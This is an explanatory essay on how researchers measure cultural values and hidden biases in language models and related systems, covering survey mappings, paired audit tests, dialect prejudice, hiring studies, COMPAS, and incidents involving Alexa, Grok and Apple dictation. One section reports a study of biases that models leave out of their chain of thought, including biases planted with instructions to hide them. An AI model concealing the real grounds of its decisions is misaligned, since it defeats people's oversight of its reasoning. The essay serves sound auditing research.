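The most common method borrows from sociology. The World Values Survey has asked people around the world about their values since the 1980s. Two political scientists, Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel, used ten of its measures to place countries on a map with two axes. One axis runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from "survival" values, which put security first, to "self-expression" values such as tolerance and political participation. *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* (2026) lists the ten measures: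 happiness, trust in other people, respect for authority, signing petitions, the importance of God, national pride, the acceptability of homosexuality and of abortion, and two indexes that combine several answers.

Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, put five of OpenAI's models on this map as follows:

1. They told the model, "You are an average human being responding to the following survey question."
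2. They asked the ten questions in English, with instructions to reply only in the survey's format.
3. They repeated this with nine other descriptions, such as "typical person" and "world citizen". (GPT-3 got only the first, because OpenAI withdrew it.)
4. They converted each set of answers into two coordinates with the formula that places the countries, and averaged the results.
5. They measured the straight-line distance from the model to each of 107 countries and territories:

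d = √((x₁ − x₂)² + (y₁ − y₂)²)

| Model | Two nearest | Furthest |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | Sweden (0.24), Norway (0.58) | Jordan (5.14) |
| GPT-4 | Australia (0.86), Iceland (0.97) | Jordan (4.19) |
| GPT-4-turbo | Netherlands (0.21), Switzerland (0.28) | Jordan (4.34) |
| GPT-4o | Finland (0.20), Andorra (0.21) | Jordan (4.10) |

All five models leaned towards self-expression values. On the other axis they varied, with no trend over time.

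These models are now old, but researchers still use the method. The table shows that a model's position on the map reveals little about its training data. GPT-4o is near Andorra, which has about 80,000 inhabitants and is not a plausible source of the model's values. The United States, where OpenAI is based and which produces much of the English-language web, is not among the three nearest countries for any of the four models.

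In a second experiment, Tao and colleagues told the models to answer as someone born and living in a particular country. The distance between GPT-4o's answers and those of Jordanians fell from 4.10 to 0.36, so the model had evidently learned enough to answer much as Jordanians do. For Finland, the same instruction moved the model's answers further away, from 0.20 to 2.43. Its default answers are therefore a poor guide to which countries its training data covered well.

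Because the default prompt asks the model to answer as an average human being, accurate answers would put it somewhere near the middle of the map. GPT-4o's position near Finland may therefore reflect a mistaken picture of the average person as much as any values of its own.

Tao and colleagues offer three possible causes for the lean towards self-expression: the English prompts, the training text and the values of an American development team. They suggest that human ratings in post-training may have made GPT-3.5-turbo more secular than GPT-3, but describe their explanations for the later changes as speculation. The survey can't separate the three causes because all of them were present in every model.

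Newer studies have changed parts of the procedure. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) asks GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B 101 questions in seven languages, and compares the spread of their answers with the spread among people in each country. The spread matters because a country evenly split over abortion can have the same average answer as one where everyone takes a middle position. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) replaces the direct questions with situations that require a choice, and converts the probability of each answer to the survey's scale.

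### The developer's country and the language of the question

If models take on the outlook of the place they come from, models from different countries should answer the same questions differently. To test this, Buyl and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators*, asked models to describe several thousand political figures, without asking for their opinions, and then had each model rate how favourable its own description was. Western and non-Western models disagreed about people on opposing sides of geopolitical conflicts. The same model also rated figures differently in Chinese and in English.

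If the language of the question alone changes the answer, comparing a Chinese model questioned in Chinese with an American one questioned in English mixes the effect of language with that of the model's origin. To separate them, testers need to question every model in every language. Even then, the developer's country can be hard to define. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026), which repeats Tao's mapping with models for several regions, classifies AceGPT-7B by its Arabic-speaking market because the institutions behind it are Saudi and Chinese.

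Tao and colleagues cite evidence from 14 countries that asking in the local language does not reliably produce the local population's answers. *Clash of Languages* (2026) compared 16 languages on 14 political topics and found that no language had a fixed lean, since a gap between two languages on one topic could shrink or reverse on another. A tester who asked only about immigration, for example, could draw a conclusion about Russian or Arabic that a question on taxes would contradict.

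Refusals are a more distinctive sign of origin. In *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked Chinese and foreign models 145 questions about Chinese politics. The Chinese models refused far more often, and refusal rates differed more between Chinese and foreign models than between questions asked in Chinese and in English. This counts against censored Chinese-language text as the only explanation, because a model drawing on English sources should have answered much more freely in English.

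Russian assistants have shown a similar pattern. In 2024, Alisa and Marusia, a rival from the social network VKontakte, would not answer questions about the killing of civilians in Bucha or the legal status of Donetsk and Luhansk, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia's Human Rights Chief Slams Chatbots for Dodging Ukraine War Questions* (2024). Valery Fadeyev, the head of the Russian president's human rights council, complained about these refusals. He had expected Western propaganda from ChatGPT but found that it gave both sides.

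An assistant with no connection to Russia would be very unlikely to refuse to discuss Bucha, so a refusal is good evidence of where the developer operates. It is much weaker evidence about the training data, because a company that fears its government can add a filter, write an instruction or train the model to decline. Text from state media in the training data could also shift the answers.

### Would the model give the same answer tomorrow?

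All this assumes that a model has a position to measure. Röttger and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, examined that assumption with the Political Compass Test, a popular online quiz of 62 statements. Each has four possible answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. Models often did not pick one, so earlier researchers had added instructions that forced a choice. Röttger and colleagues found that the answers depended on which of these instructions they used, changed with small rewordings, and changed again when the model could reply in its own words.

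The order of the options also affects a model's answers. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) tested 43 models on questions from an American census survey. Many favoured whichever answer was labelled A. When the order was randomised, the answers came close to chance. A model that answers at random will most resemble the group whose answers are most evenly spread, and a researcher could easily mistake that resemblance for cultural affinity.

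Some of the instability comes from the scoring. The survey's question about trust has only two answers, scored 1 and 2. A country's score is an average over many people, so it can fall anywhere between 1 and 2. A model that always gives its most probable answer can score only 1 or 2 on a single run, and a rewording that moves the probability of "trust" from 51% to 49% changes its score by a full point. Averaging over ten prompts, as Tao and colleagues did, only partly reduces this effect.

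Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) make the broadest criticism in *Randomness, Not Representation*. They found that models' apparent cultural preferences changed with the format of the question, that agreement with a culture on some issues did not predict agreement on others, and that instructions to adopt a culture had erratic effects (GPT-4o's shift away from Finland is one example). They also re-examined a result that seemed to show that GPT-4o valued lives in some countries above lives in others. The original test had forced a choice, and when they added an option for indifference, GPT-4o mostly chose it.

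These results undermine most claims that rest on a single questionnaire, but they don't show that models have no leanings. Noise would not have pushed five of OpenAI's models in the same direction, although a shared flaw in the questions might have. Tao and colleagues saw no systematic effect from their ten wordings, but they accepted that ten was not a comprehensive test.

A tester can check a finding by varying details that shouldn't affect it. For each question, they could use ten wordings, two orders of the options, and versions with and without a neutral answer. That makes 40 versions of each question, or 400 queries for the ten questions on the map, which would cost little to run. If the difference between two models is smaller than the variation in one model's answers across versions, the comparison hasn't shown that the models differ. The tester could also hold back other questions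 on the same theme until the end, to check whether an apparent leaning extends beyond the questions that suggested it.

Open-ended answers are closer to what users see, and they avoid the forced choice. But they have to be rated, and in the study by Buyl and colleagues each model rated its own answers. A model that describes a politician favourably may also rate that description too generously. Human readers, or several models from different countries, would be a useful check on a sample of the ratings.

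### "Delve"

The word "delve" has prompted one of the most specific inferences of this kind. It became much more common in scientific abstracts after ChatGPT's release, and people came to treat it as a mark of machine writing. In April 2024 Alex Hern suggested in the Guardian that ChatGPT's use of the word came from Africa. AI companies had outsourced the rating of answers to workers in African countries, and "delve" is more common in Nigerian business English than in British or American English. On this theory, the raters rewarded answers that sounded right to them, and post-training taught the model to write that way.

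In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024), Juzek and Ward identified 21 words whose use in scientific abstracts had risen sharply, probably because of language models. They found little sign that the training text or the models' architecture caused the overuse. They then compared two versions of Meta's Llama 2, one before and one after training on human ratings. Abstracts with the overused words were more predictable to the later version, relative to other abstracts, than to the earlier one, which points to post-training as the cause. But when they asked people to compare texts with and without such words, the results were inconclusive, and readers seemed to react differently to "delve" than to the other words, perhaps because it was already notorious.

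A second study by the same researchers, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), imitated the rating process more closely, and this time participants tended to prefer the versions with the overused words. Human ratings are therefore a credible cause of the overuse. The African part of the theory remains open, because in both studies the researchers had neither the ratings behind ChatGPT nor a list of the people who gave them, and the model they examined was Meta's.

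The popularity of "delve" in Nigeria only modestly supports Hern's theory, because raters elsewhere may also reward prose that sounds formal and learned. A direct test would give the same pairs of answers to raters in Lagos, Nairobi, London and Chicago, train a separate copy of the same model on each group's choices, and compare how often each copy uses the word.

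## How are hidden biases found by comparing a system's answers?

The paired test comes from field studies of job discrimination. In the best-known one, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered American job advertisements with invented résumés, some with names more common among white people and others with names more common among Black people. Employers called back applicants with white-sounding names more often. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, place tests of language models in this tradition. Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025), in *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, credit Sandvig and colleagues with first proposing audits of algorithms, in which a tester queries a system many times and compares how it treats different groups.

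A language model is easier to test than an employer. An employer who received the same résumé under two names would notice, but a model that starts each conversation afresh will not. The test then has four steps:

1. Choose one feature, such as the applicant's name, and two values for it.
2. Collect many applications and make two copies of each that differ only in that feature.
3. Send every copy in a new conversation with the same instructions and settings. Send some copies more than once, because a model can give different answers to the same input.
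4. Compare the decisions.

Choosing the feature is hard because a name can suggest a person's class, age or religion as well as race. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, used software to pick the 40 most distinctive first names for each of five ethnic groups, and the "Arab" list includes Rajesh and Arlene. A test with those names measures the effect of the names, which may differ from the effect of being Arab.

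### How large a difference is convincing?

Suppose a model approves 52% of loan applications under one set of names and 46% under another. To judge whether chance could explain the gap, testers divide it by its standard error, which is roughly the size of gap that chance alone tends to produce:

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two approval rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applications, and p is the overall approval rate (49%). With 100 applications in each group, z is about 0.85. If the names made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur about 40% of the time, so the result is weak evidence. With 1,000 in each group, z is about 2.7 and the corresponding probability, called the p-value, is 0.7%. Researchers conventionally call a result significant if its p-value is below 5%, which requires a z of at least about 2.

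The 1,000 applications have to be different. Sending one application 1,000 times precisely measures how the model treats that application but gives almost no information about how it treats others.

The formula treats the two groups as unrelated, which wastes information if each application was submitted under both names. McNemar's test uses only the pairs in which the decision changed. Suppose 100 pairs produce the same 52% and 46%, and the decision changed in just six pairs, always in favour of the first name. If each change were equally likely to favour either name, all six would favour the same one only one time in 32. If the decision instead changed in 30 pairs, 18 one way and 12 the other, the approval rates would be the same, but chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 36% of the time. So the same gap can be fairly good evidence of bias or almost none, depending on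 how often the model changes its decision at random.

### What happens when testers try many features?

A tester who checks 100 features that have no effect, using a 5% significance threshold for each, should expect about five false alarms. If the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is over 99%. A report that lists only those five results will look convincing, even though all five are false.

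The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. With 100 tests, each p-value has to be below 0.05%. Even 1,000 applications in each group would not be enough for the gap between 52% and 46% to meet this standard; it would take about 1,700.

The Bonferroni correction limits the chance of even one false alarm, so it misses many real effects. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false alarms among the results that pass. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05%, the second with 0.10%, the tenth with 0.50% and so on. It accepts every result up to the last one that falls below its threshold. Törnberg ran 2,964 tests on names (19 models, 39 judgements and four minority groups), enough to produce about 148 false alarms at the uncorrected threshold. 116 results remained after the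 Benjamini-Hochberg correction.

Testers can also check a surprising result on applications they didn't use to find it. This requires more queries but no special statistics, and a reader can easily see why it works.

### Why not simply ask the model?

Direct questions about race or sex are a poor way to find bias. A model's survey answers change when the questions are slightly reworded, and developers train models not to make offensive statements about named groups. A model can answer every such question without showing bias and still treat people from different groups differently when the prompt doesn't mention the group.

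Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues showed how much the two can differ in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024). They adapted the matched guise method from sociolinguistics, in which listeners judge speakers from recordings in different languages or dialects. They put 2,019 tweets in African American English, and translations of them into standard American English, into sentences such as "a person who says … tends to be". They then compared the probabilities that the models gave to adjectives such as "intelligent" or "lazy" as the next word. They also ran the test on unrelated tweets in the two dialects. The prompts never mentioned race.

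An earlier version of the study, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), lists the adjectives that each model associated most strongly with African Americans when asked openly, and with speakers of the dialect when race went unmentioned:

| Model | Asked openly about African Americans | Shown text in African American English |
|---|---|---|
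| GPT-3.5 | brilliant, passionate, musical, imaginative, artistic | lazy, aggressive, dirty, rude, suspicious |
| GPT-4 | passionate, intelligent, ambitious, artistic, brilliant | suspicious, aggressive, loud, rude, ignorant |

The dialect also affected the models' decisions. In imaginary trials where a tweet was the only evidence, the 2024 models chose conviction in 68.7% of cases when the tweet was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English. When told that the defendant had committed murder, they chose death over life in prison in 27.7% of cases with African American English and 22.8% with standard English. No court decides cases this way, so these figures can't be used to estimate the harm done by any real system.

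It is less certain that dialect was the part of the wording responsible. Harvey and colleagues found that the crowdworkers who translated the tweets had also made them more formal. The workers' instructions were to fix punctuation and remove emoticons, and many also removed swear words without being asked. Among the pairs that Harvey and colleagues found by searching for common swear words, over 10% had more of these words in the original than in the translation. Swearing might well make a model's judgement of a writer more negative, whatever the dialect.

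This objection weakens the study but does not refute it. Hofmann and colleagues also tested eight individual features of the dialect, such as a dropped "is" or the use of "finna" for the near future, and each one alone brought out the stereotypes. Text in Appalachian English and text with random errors did not produce the same pattern.

### Do newer models do the same?

Mostly, yes. Törnberg tested 19 models between January and March 2026, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In one experiment, the models read short self-introductions that differed only in the first name, such as "I enjoy quiet moments at home. Routine suits me fine", and answered yes or no to questions about the person. In the other, they read the same introductions in standard English or African American English. The table gives the average change in the share of "yes" answers, in percentage points:

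| Judgement | Black name instead of white name | African American English instead of standard English |
|---|---|---|
| Hireable | +3.1 | −30.5 |
| Self-disciplined | −6.0 | −14.8 |
| Educated speaker | −2.0 | −68.8 |
| Professional tone | −0.9 | −77.4 |

All 19 models rated people with Black names as slightly more hireable on average, though the effect was too small to be significant in any single model. All 19 also rated speakers of African American English as less hireable, and this effect was significant in 14. An auditor who tested only how names affect hiring ratings would have concluded that the models had no bias against Black applicants, or a small bias in their favour.

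Some of the dialect gaps are easier to excuse than others. People usually mean standard English by a "professional tone", so a model that marks down "ain't" may only be reflecting a convention, though Törnberg rejects this defence. Llama 4 Maverick's judgements about prison are harder to defend. Given introductions with the same content, it judged that none of the standard English speakers had been in prison but that 22% of the others had.

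The size of the gaps may partly reflect the design. Törnberg sent the texts in batches of ten that mixed the two dialects, so a model could compare them. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) had three models rate the tweets from the 2024 study on 12 traits. The differences were much larger when a model saw both versions of a tweet together than when it rated each alone. A model that ranks applicants against each other may therefore be more biased than one that assesses them one by one. The experiment shares the problems of the tweet pairs, and side-by-side comparison probably also makes the differences in swearing more obvious.

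Kondapally and colleagues also found that bias grew when the prompt named the dialect. They added this label to a text that was still in the dialect, so their result does not necessarily contradict the flattering adjectives that GPT-4 produced when Hofmann and colleagues asked it openly about African Americans in general.

Results are more mixed when a test doesn't ask the models for a judgement. In *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026), all six models tested gave a higher probability to a continuation in standard English than to one in African American English after reading a passage in that dialect. When the models had to choose between two continuations, Gemma-3 picked the matching dialect 63% of the time, while Phi-4 picked standard English 60% of the time.

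### What happens in a realistic hiring task?

Karvonen and Marks found that a model can pass a simple paired test and fail a realistic one. They asked models to decide which candidates to interview and told them not to discriminate. Given only a résumé and a short prompt, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and other leading models showed little bias by race or sex. The researchers then added details a real employer might include, such as a description of the company's culture from its careers page, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The gaps in interview rates rose to as much as 12%. Wherever a gap appeared, it favoured Black candidates over white ones or women over men.

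The models showed a similar bias when résumés had no name but mentioned an alumni group at a historically Black college, such as Morehouse, or a mostly white one, such as Emory. So removing names from applications doesn't guarantee equal treatment.

Other hiring tests have found less bias. In *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026), a model that matched freelancers to projects put minimal weight on their sex and ethnicity. This is consistent with the larger gaps, since Karvonen and Marks also found little bias in some settings. A negative result applies to the prompts tested, and the model may respond differently to an employer's own prompt.

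A positive result has the same limits but is otherwise hard to dispute. If the copies differ in only one feature and the sample is large enough, the test proves that changing the feature changes the output, for that task and that version of the system. This requires no theory of how the model works. The test doesn't show why the feature matters, and it is easy to guess wrong. The hiring results, for example, don't show the preference for white candidates that one would expect if models simply absorbed the prejudices of the web. Törnberg suggests that developers trained the models not to discriminate by name, because the public can check that kind of bias most easily, and that they overcorrected. This would explain why the dialect penalty remained, but the results of the paired tests also fit other explanations, such as an operator's hidden instruction to favour minorities.

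Even the link to race can be uncertain, since a preference for Morehouse over Emory might reflect the colleges' reputations. The best evidence that race was involved came from inside the models, which testers with black-box access cannot examine. Using a separate set of examples, Karvonen and Marks located the internal activity that differed between Black and white applicants. When they neutralised it, the preference shrank.

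### Can software find biases that nobody thought to test?

In an ordinary paired test, somebody has to think of the feature first. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated that step, and looked specifically for biases that a model leaves out of its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before an answer. Their method needs only black-box access:

1. Software sorts the applications into ten groups of similar ones and picks three from each.
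2. A language model reads these 30 and proposes features that might affect a decision. It doesn't see the decisions of the model under test.
3. For each feature, a language model rewrites applications in two versions, one that adds or strengthens the feature and one that removes or weakens it. Another model rejects features whose rewrites change too much else. This check removed 42% of the candidates.
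4. The model under test decides on both versions, first for a small sample and then for larger ones. The software drops features that look hopeless along the way.
5. McNemar's test, with a Bonferroni correction, picks out the features that change decisions.
6. A language model reads the reasoning in the pairs where the decision changed. If more than 30% of them cite the feature as a reason, it doesn't count as an unmentioned bias.

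Arcuschin and colleagues applied this method to seven models on three tasks, using 1,336 job applications, 2,500 loan applications and 1,500 university applications. Most effects were between 2 and 6 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, approved loans 3.7 points more often when a sentence in the application identified the applicant as a member of a minority religion. It cited religion in only 12% of the cases where the decision changed. In one pair of applications, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as a serious problem in one version and as acceptable in the other.

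The search also found features that similar earlier studies had not covered. QwQ-32B preferred job candidates who spoke Spanish, although the job didn't require it, and two Gemma models preferred loan applications written in a formal tone. A bank might consider some such preferences reasonable, so people still have to judge whether the features the method finds should affect decisions.

To see how much the method misses, Arcuschin and colleagues planted biases in a Gemma model through its system prompt. In half of the 80 cases, the prompt told the model to keep the bias out of its reasoning, and the search found 85% of these biases. In the other half, the model stated the bias openly, and the search correctly excluded them all. This is a good result, but it covers only biases the testers had thought of. The method doesn't test features that the language model fails to propose in step 2.

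A third of the findings have 95% confidence intervals that include zero, so individual findings need some caution. The direction of the effects is more convincing, since all 22 of the gender effects that the researchers counted favoured women and all 21 of the race and ethnicity effects favoured minorities. However, many of these 43 effects repeat the same test with a different rewrite, so they are not all independent. Finding no unmentioned biases can also be misleading. Grok 4.1 Fast had none in university admissions, largely because it mentioned applicants' race and sex so often that the filter removed those features.

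### How can outsiders audit a finished chatbot?

The tests so far queried language models directly. A company's chatbot adds a system prompt, filters and often retrieval to the model, and its users want help with a task. Harvey and colleagues therefore propose measuring whether the chatbot works equally well in different dialects. An outside auditor chooses a chatbot, collects realistic questions, rewrites them in several dialects, sends every version to the chatbot, and compares the quality of the answers.

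Such an auditor needs a way to send enough questions, which may mean typing them by hand. The auditor could instead build a copy of the chatbot and test it automatically, but this requires knowing the underlying model and system prompt, and the copy will lack any filters the auditor can't reproduce. The auditor also needs to define a good answer, because a shop's chatbot should answer a direct question, while a tutoring chatbot may be right to refuse.

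Harvey and colleagues tried this on Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, with 720 questions typed into the mobile app. Rufus gave significantly more wrong answers to questions in African American, Indian and Singaporean English than in standard English. Much of the trouble came from missing verbs. When a question about a product included the verb, as in "Is this jacket machine washable?", Rufus got 6 of 108 wrong. When the verb was missing, as in "This jacket machine washable?", it got 25 of 36 wrong, usually by searching for other jackets. Because the finding is so specific, Amazon could fix the fault without knowing where it came from.

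They also built a copy of Rufus from GPT-4o-mini and a system prompt that someone had posted online. The copy and the original agreed over 90% of the time on whether to express uncertainty. This is weaker evidence that the two are alike if both rarely expressed uncertainty, because any two chatbots that rarely do so will agree most of the time.

The dialects in this audit were synthetic. Ideally, speakers of each dialect would write the questions, but recruiting them is expensive. Harvey and colleagues advise against having a language model imitate a dialect, because models exaggerate its features. They used Multi-VALUE, a program that applies grammatical rules from a database compiled by linguists, and it had problems of its own:

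- It changes grammar and some spellings but not vocabulary, so the result may not resemble what anyone would type.
- The database lists 76 features for Appalachian English but only 32 for Chicano English, even counting the rare ones. Many "Chicano" questions came out identical to the originals, while some "Appalachian" ones had so many changes that the researchers discarded them and tried again.
- Speakers had checked the program's output for four of the five dialects but not for Singaporean English.

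The audit found no significant penalty for Chicano English, but so many questions were unchanged that it had little chance of detecting one. Harvey and colleagues also point out that a test with generated text can reveal bias against text in African American English, which is not quite the same as bias against Black Americans.

### What if auditors have only records?

Sometimes outsiders can't send inputs to a system. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica investigated COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Its maker, Northpointe (now equivant), kept the formula secret. ProPublica could not fill in the questionnaire for invented defendants, so it obtained the scores of real defendants in Broward County, Florida, and matched them with the defendants' criminal records.

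ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* tests for an effect of race using logistic regression, which estimates how each of several factors affects the odds of an outcome while the others stay the same. The outcome was a medium or high score, and the factors were race, sex, age, number of previous offences, the seriousness of the charge and whether the person was arrested again within two years. Being Black multiplied the odds by about 1.6. For a man aged 25 to 45 facing a felony charge, with no previous offences or later arrest, that raises the chance of a medium or high score from about 18% to 26%. ProPublica's statement that Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score comes from this comparison. Its main article said that the test "isolated the effect of race".

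A regression controls for a factor only if it includes that factor and describes its effect correctly. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, argued that ProPublica had modelled the effect of age incorrectly. Northpointe's documentation implied that the score fell in a straight line as people got older. Rudin and colleagues plotted the lowest score at each age, assuming it belonged to someone with no other risk factors, and found that it fell steeply among the young and more slowly later on. Black defendants in Broward County were younger on average, so a regression with the wrong age curve can attribute some of the effect of age to race. After Rudin and colleagues subtracted their age curve from the scores, knowing a defendant's race barely improved predictions of what remained. One of their models had a typical error of 0.533 without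 race and 0.524 with it. They concluded that COMPAS depended on race weakly at most, after allowing for age and criminal history.

Rudin and colleagues wrongly say that ProPublica assumed a linear effect of age. Its published analysis grouped defendants into three bands: under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45. Their objection still has force, because the bands treat a 25-year-old and a 45-year-old as the same. According to Rudin and colleagues' curve, the younger person's raw score would be about 0.8 higher, which is more than the typical error of their models.

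They also cannot prove their alternative, because they had none of the answers to the questions about work, education and drug use that feed into the score. They acknowledge that only the designers of COMPAS could check their hypotheses. The number of inputs is also in dispute. Rudin and colleagues wrote that COMPAS used 137, the number of items on its questionnaire, but equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances*, a reply to a different article, maintains that most of those items play no part in the risk score.

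ProPublica's other main finding doesn't depend on the regression. Among defendants who were not arrested again within two years, 45% of Black defendants had received a medium or high score, compared with 23% of white defendants. This gap doesn't show that COMPAS used race or a substitute for it. Rudin and colleagues found that a simple formula based on age alone was just as unequal by this measure. *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, a rejoinder in a journal published by the federal courts, likewise concluded that ProPublica had not shown COMPAS to be racially biased.

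If either side had been able to run COMPAS, it could have settled the argument about age in an afternoon by entering the same invented defendant at every age from 18 to 80. It could then have changed the answers about jobs and schooling one at a time to see which raised the score and by how much.

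## Does a bias come from the training data or from another part of the system?

In February 2025, iPhone owners posted videos of themselves saying "racist" to Apple's dictation feature, which briefly displayed "Trump" before correcting it. Training data was an obvious possible cause. According to AppleInsider's *No, Apple isn't subliminally calling Trump a racist*, the two words had probably appeared near each other so often over the past decade that Apple's software came to associate them.

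Training on articles that put "Trump" and "racist" side by side would make a recogniser more likely to predict one word near the other, but would do little to make it write one in place of the other.

In the Associated Press' *Apple to fix iPhone dictation glitch* (2025), Apple says that iPhones showed "Trump" when people said "racist" because its speech recognition models may show words with some phonetic overlap, and that other words containing an "r" had triggered the same fault. MacRumors also saw "Rhett" and "Rouch" appear before the phone settled on "racist", as one might expect from software that displays its guesses while a person is still speaking. But unlike "Trump", both of those begin with the same sound as "racist". Peter Bell, a professor of speech technology at the University of Edinburgh, told the BBC that Apple's explanation was "just not plausible", because such models learn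 from extensive speech data. People of Color in Tech (2025) reports that he thought it more likely that someone had altered the software.

John Burkey, a former member of Apple's Siri team, suspected a prank. He said the fault began after an update to Apple's servers, according to 9to5Mac. A prank could still have involved training data, and iClarified quotes Burkey as asking whether someone had slipped the word into the data or the code. A few recordings of "racist" labelled "Trump" would be a cause in the training data, though a very different one from ten years of news coverage.

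I find Bell's account more plausible than Apple's, but neither came with evidence that outsiders could check. Outsiders also had very little time to collect their own evidence, since the Associated Press could no longer reproduce the fault a day after it emerged.

### Lists and hidden instructions

The cause is clearer in a case from September 2024, when a woman asked Amazon's Alexa why she should vote for Donald Trump and it replied that it could not promote a specific party or candidate. When she asked the same question about Kamala Harris, it gave several reasons. This was a small paired test. Fox Business' *Amazon Alexa gives starkly different answers* (2024) reports the same result on several speaker models. Graham (2024), a Republican senator, wrote to Amazon's chief executive the day after a video of the exchange spread, saying that many conservatives saw the replies as "exhibit A"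 of large companies' liberal bias.

*Amazon Alexa's pro-Harris responses weren't pre-programmed* (Fox Business) reports another explanation, which Amazon gave to congressional staff, according to a source familiar with the briefing. Amazon's staff write manual overrides, which are fixed replies to certain questions. They had written them for Trump and Joe Biden but not for Harris, who entered the race when Biden withdrew on 21 July. Few people were asking about her. In the 43 days after Biden withdrew, users asked 14,000 times for reasons to vote for Trump and 225 times for reasons to vote for Harris.

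So the refusal came from a list, while a language model wrote the praise. The Washington Post's *Amazon's Alexa favored Harris over Trump after AI upgrade* (2024), drawing on internal documents, identifies the model as Info LLM, which Amazon had added in late 2023 to make Alexa more accurate. The video is not evidence that this model preferred Harris, because the override kept it from answering about Trump. A tester could have made a fairer comparison by asking about senators from both parties, since Amazon's overrides covered only presidential candidates at the time.

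In the same week, Amazon's staff noticed that Alexa was still naming Robert F. Kennedy Jr. as a candidate after he had dropped out, an error that did not involve Info LLM. An outsider who attributed both faults to one biased model would have been wrong about at least one.

Whether a bias comes from training or from another part of the system matters to regulators. *Chilling Political Dissent* (Calvert, 2026) describes a policy that the US Federal Trade Commission proposed in July 2026, aimed at companies that secretly train models to give ideologically distorted answers to factual questions. A company that forgot to add a name to a list has not done this, even if its users see the same replies.

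Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, gave an irrelevant reply in May 2025 because of its instructions. When a baseball podcast asked for a player's statistics, Grok gave them and then wrote about attacks on white farmers in South Africa. According to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025), xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to the system prompt at about 3:15 that morning. The reply itself suggested that the training data was not the cause, because texts about baseball statistics rarely go on to discuss South African farms. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February, and that it has since published Grok's system prompts.

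Publishing the prompts did not make the next failure easy to diagnose. In July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, pointed to a line that xAI had just added to the public prompt, which told Grok not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. Two days later, xAI blamed different lines. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), an update on the night of 7 July had brought discarded instructions back into use for 16 hours. Willison (2025) reproduces xAI's account, in which xAI says it found the lines responsible by ablation, which means removing parts of a system to see what changes. One line told Grok to "tell it like it is" without fear of offending the politically correct, and another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. If xAI is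 right, the public prompt did not include all of Grok's instructions.

Musk also blamed the training. In a post quoted in Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI Apologizes for Grok's Antisemitic Rants That Praised Hitler* (2025), he wrote that he had spent hours trying to fix the problem with the system prompt, but there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". The two explanations are compatible. An instruction to be blunt doesn't mention Hitler, so the model must have got that material from somewhere else. Different training or a different instruction might have been enough to prevent the behaviour. There is then no single cause to find, but one can still ask what would happen if xAI changed either part.

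Correcting for bias can introduce new errors. In February 2024 Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from making pictures of people after users shared historically inaccurate and sometimes offensive examples. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, attribute the errors to the developer's intervention after pretraining, and cite a report that Google admitted the generator would sometimes "overcompensate" for diversity. Training pictures from the historical periods depicted are unlikely to have taught the model this mistake. The generated pictures alone do not show whether the correction was made in later training or through hidden instructions that changed the user's request before it reached the model.

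### Checks that need only black-box access

The easiest thing to check is when the behaviour began. Training does not continue while a model is in use unless the developer updates it, so a behaviour that appears overnight suggests a new prompt, a new filter, different retrieved documents or a new version of the model. A company can replace a model without telling anyone. The check requires records from before the change. MacRumors could not tell whether the dictation fault was new or people had only just noticed it.

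A tester who asks the same questions every day avoids this problem. Suppose 20% of today's replies show a behaviour that none of the 30 replies saved last week showed. If the rate had been the same last week, the chance of getting 30 replies without the behaviour would have been 0.8³⁰, or about 0.1%.

A sudden disappearance is less informative, because it shows how the company repaired the fault, not where it came from. Amazon stopped Alexa's answers about Harris within two hours of the video by writing another override, which left Info LLM unchanged. A tester can check for this kind of repair by rewording the question. If the old behaviour returns, the company has probably hidden the fault rather than fixed it. When users asked Alexa why they should *not* vote for Trump, it gave reasons, and Amazon's staff had to add a separate block for that response.

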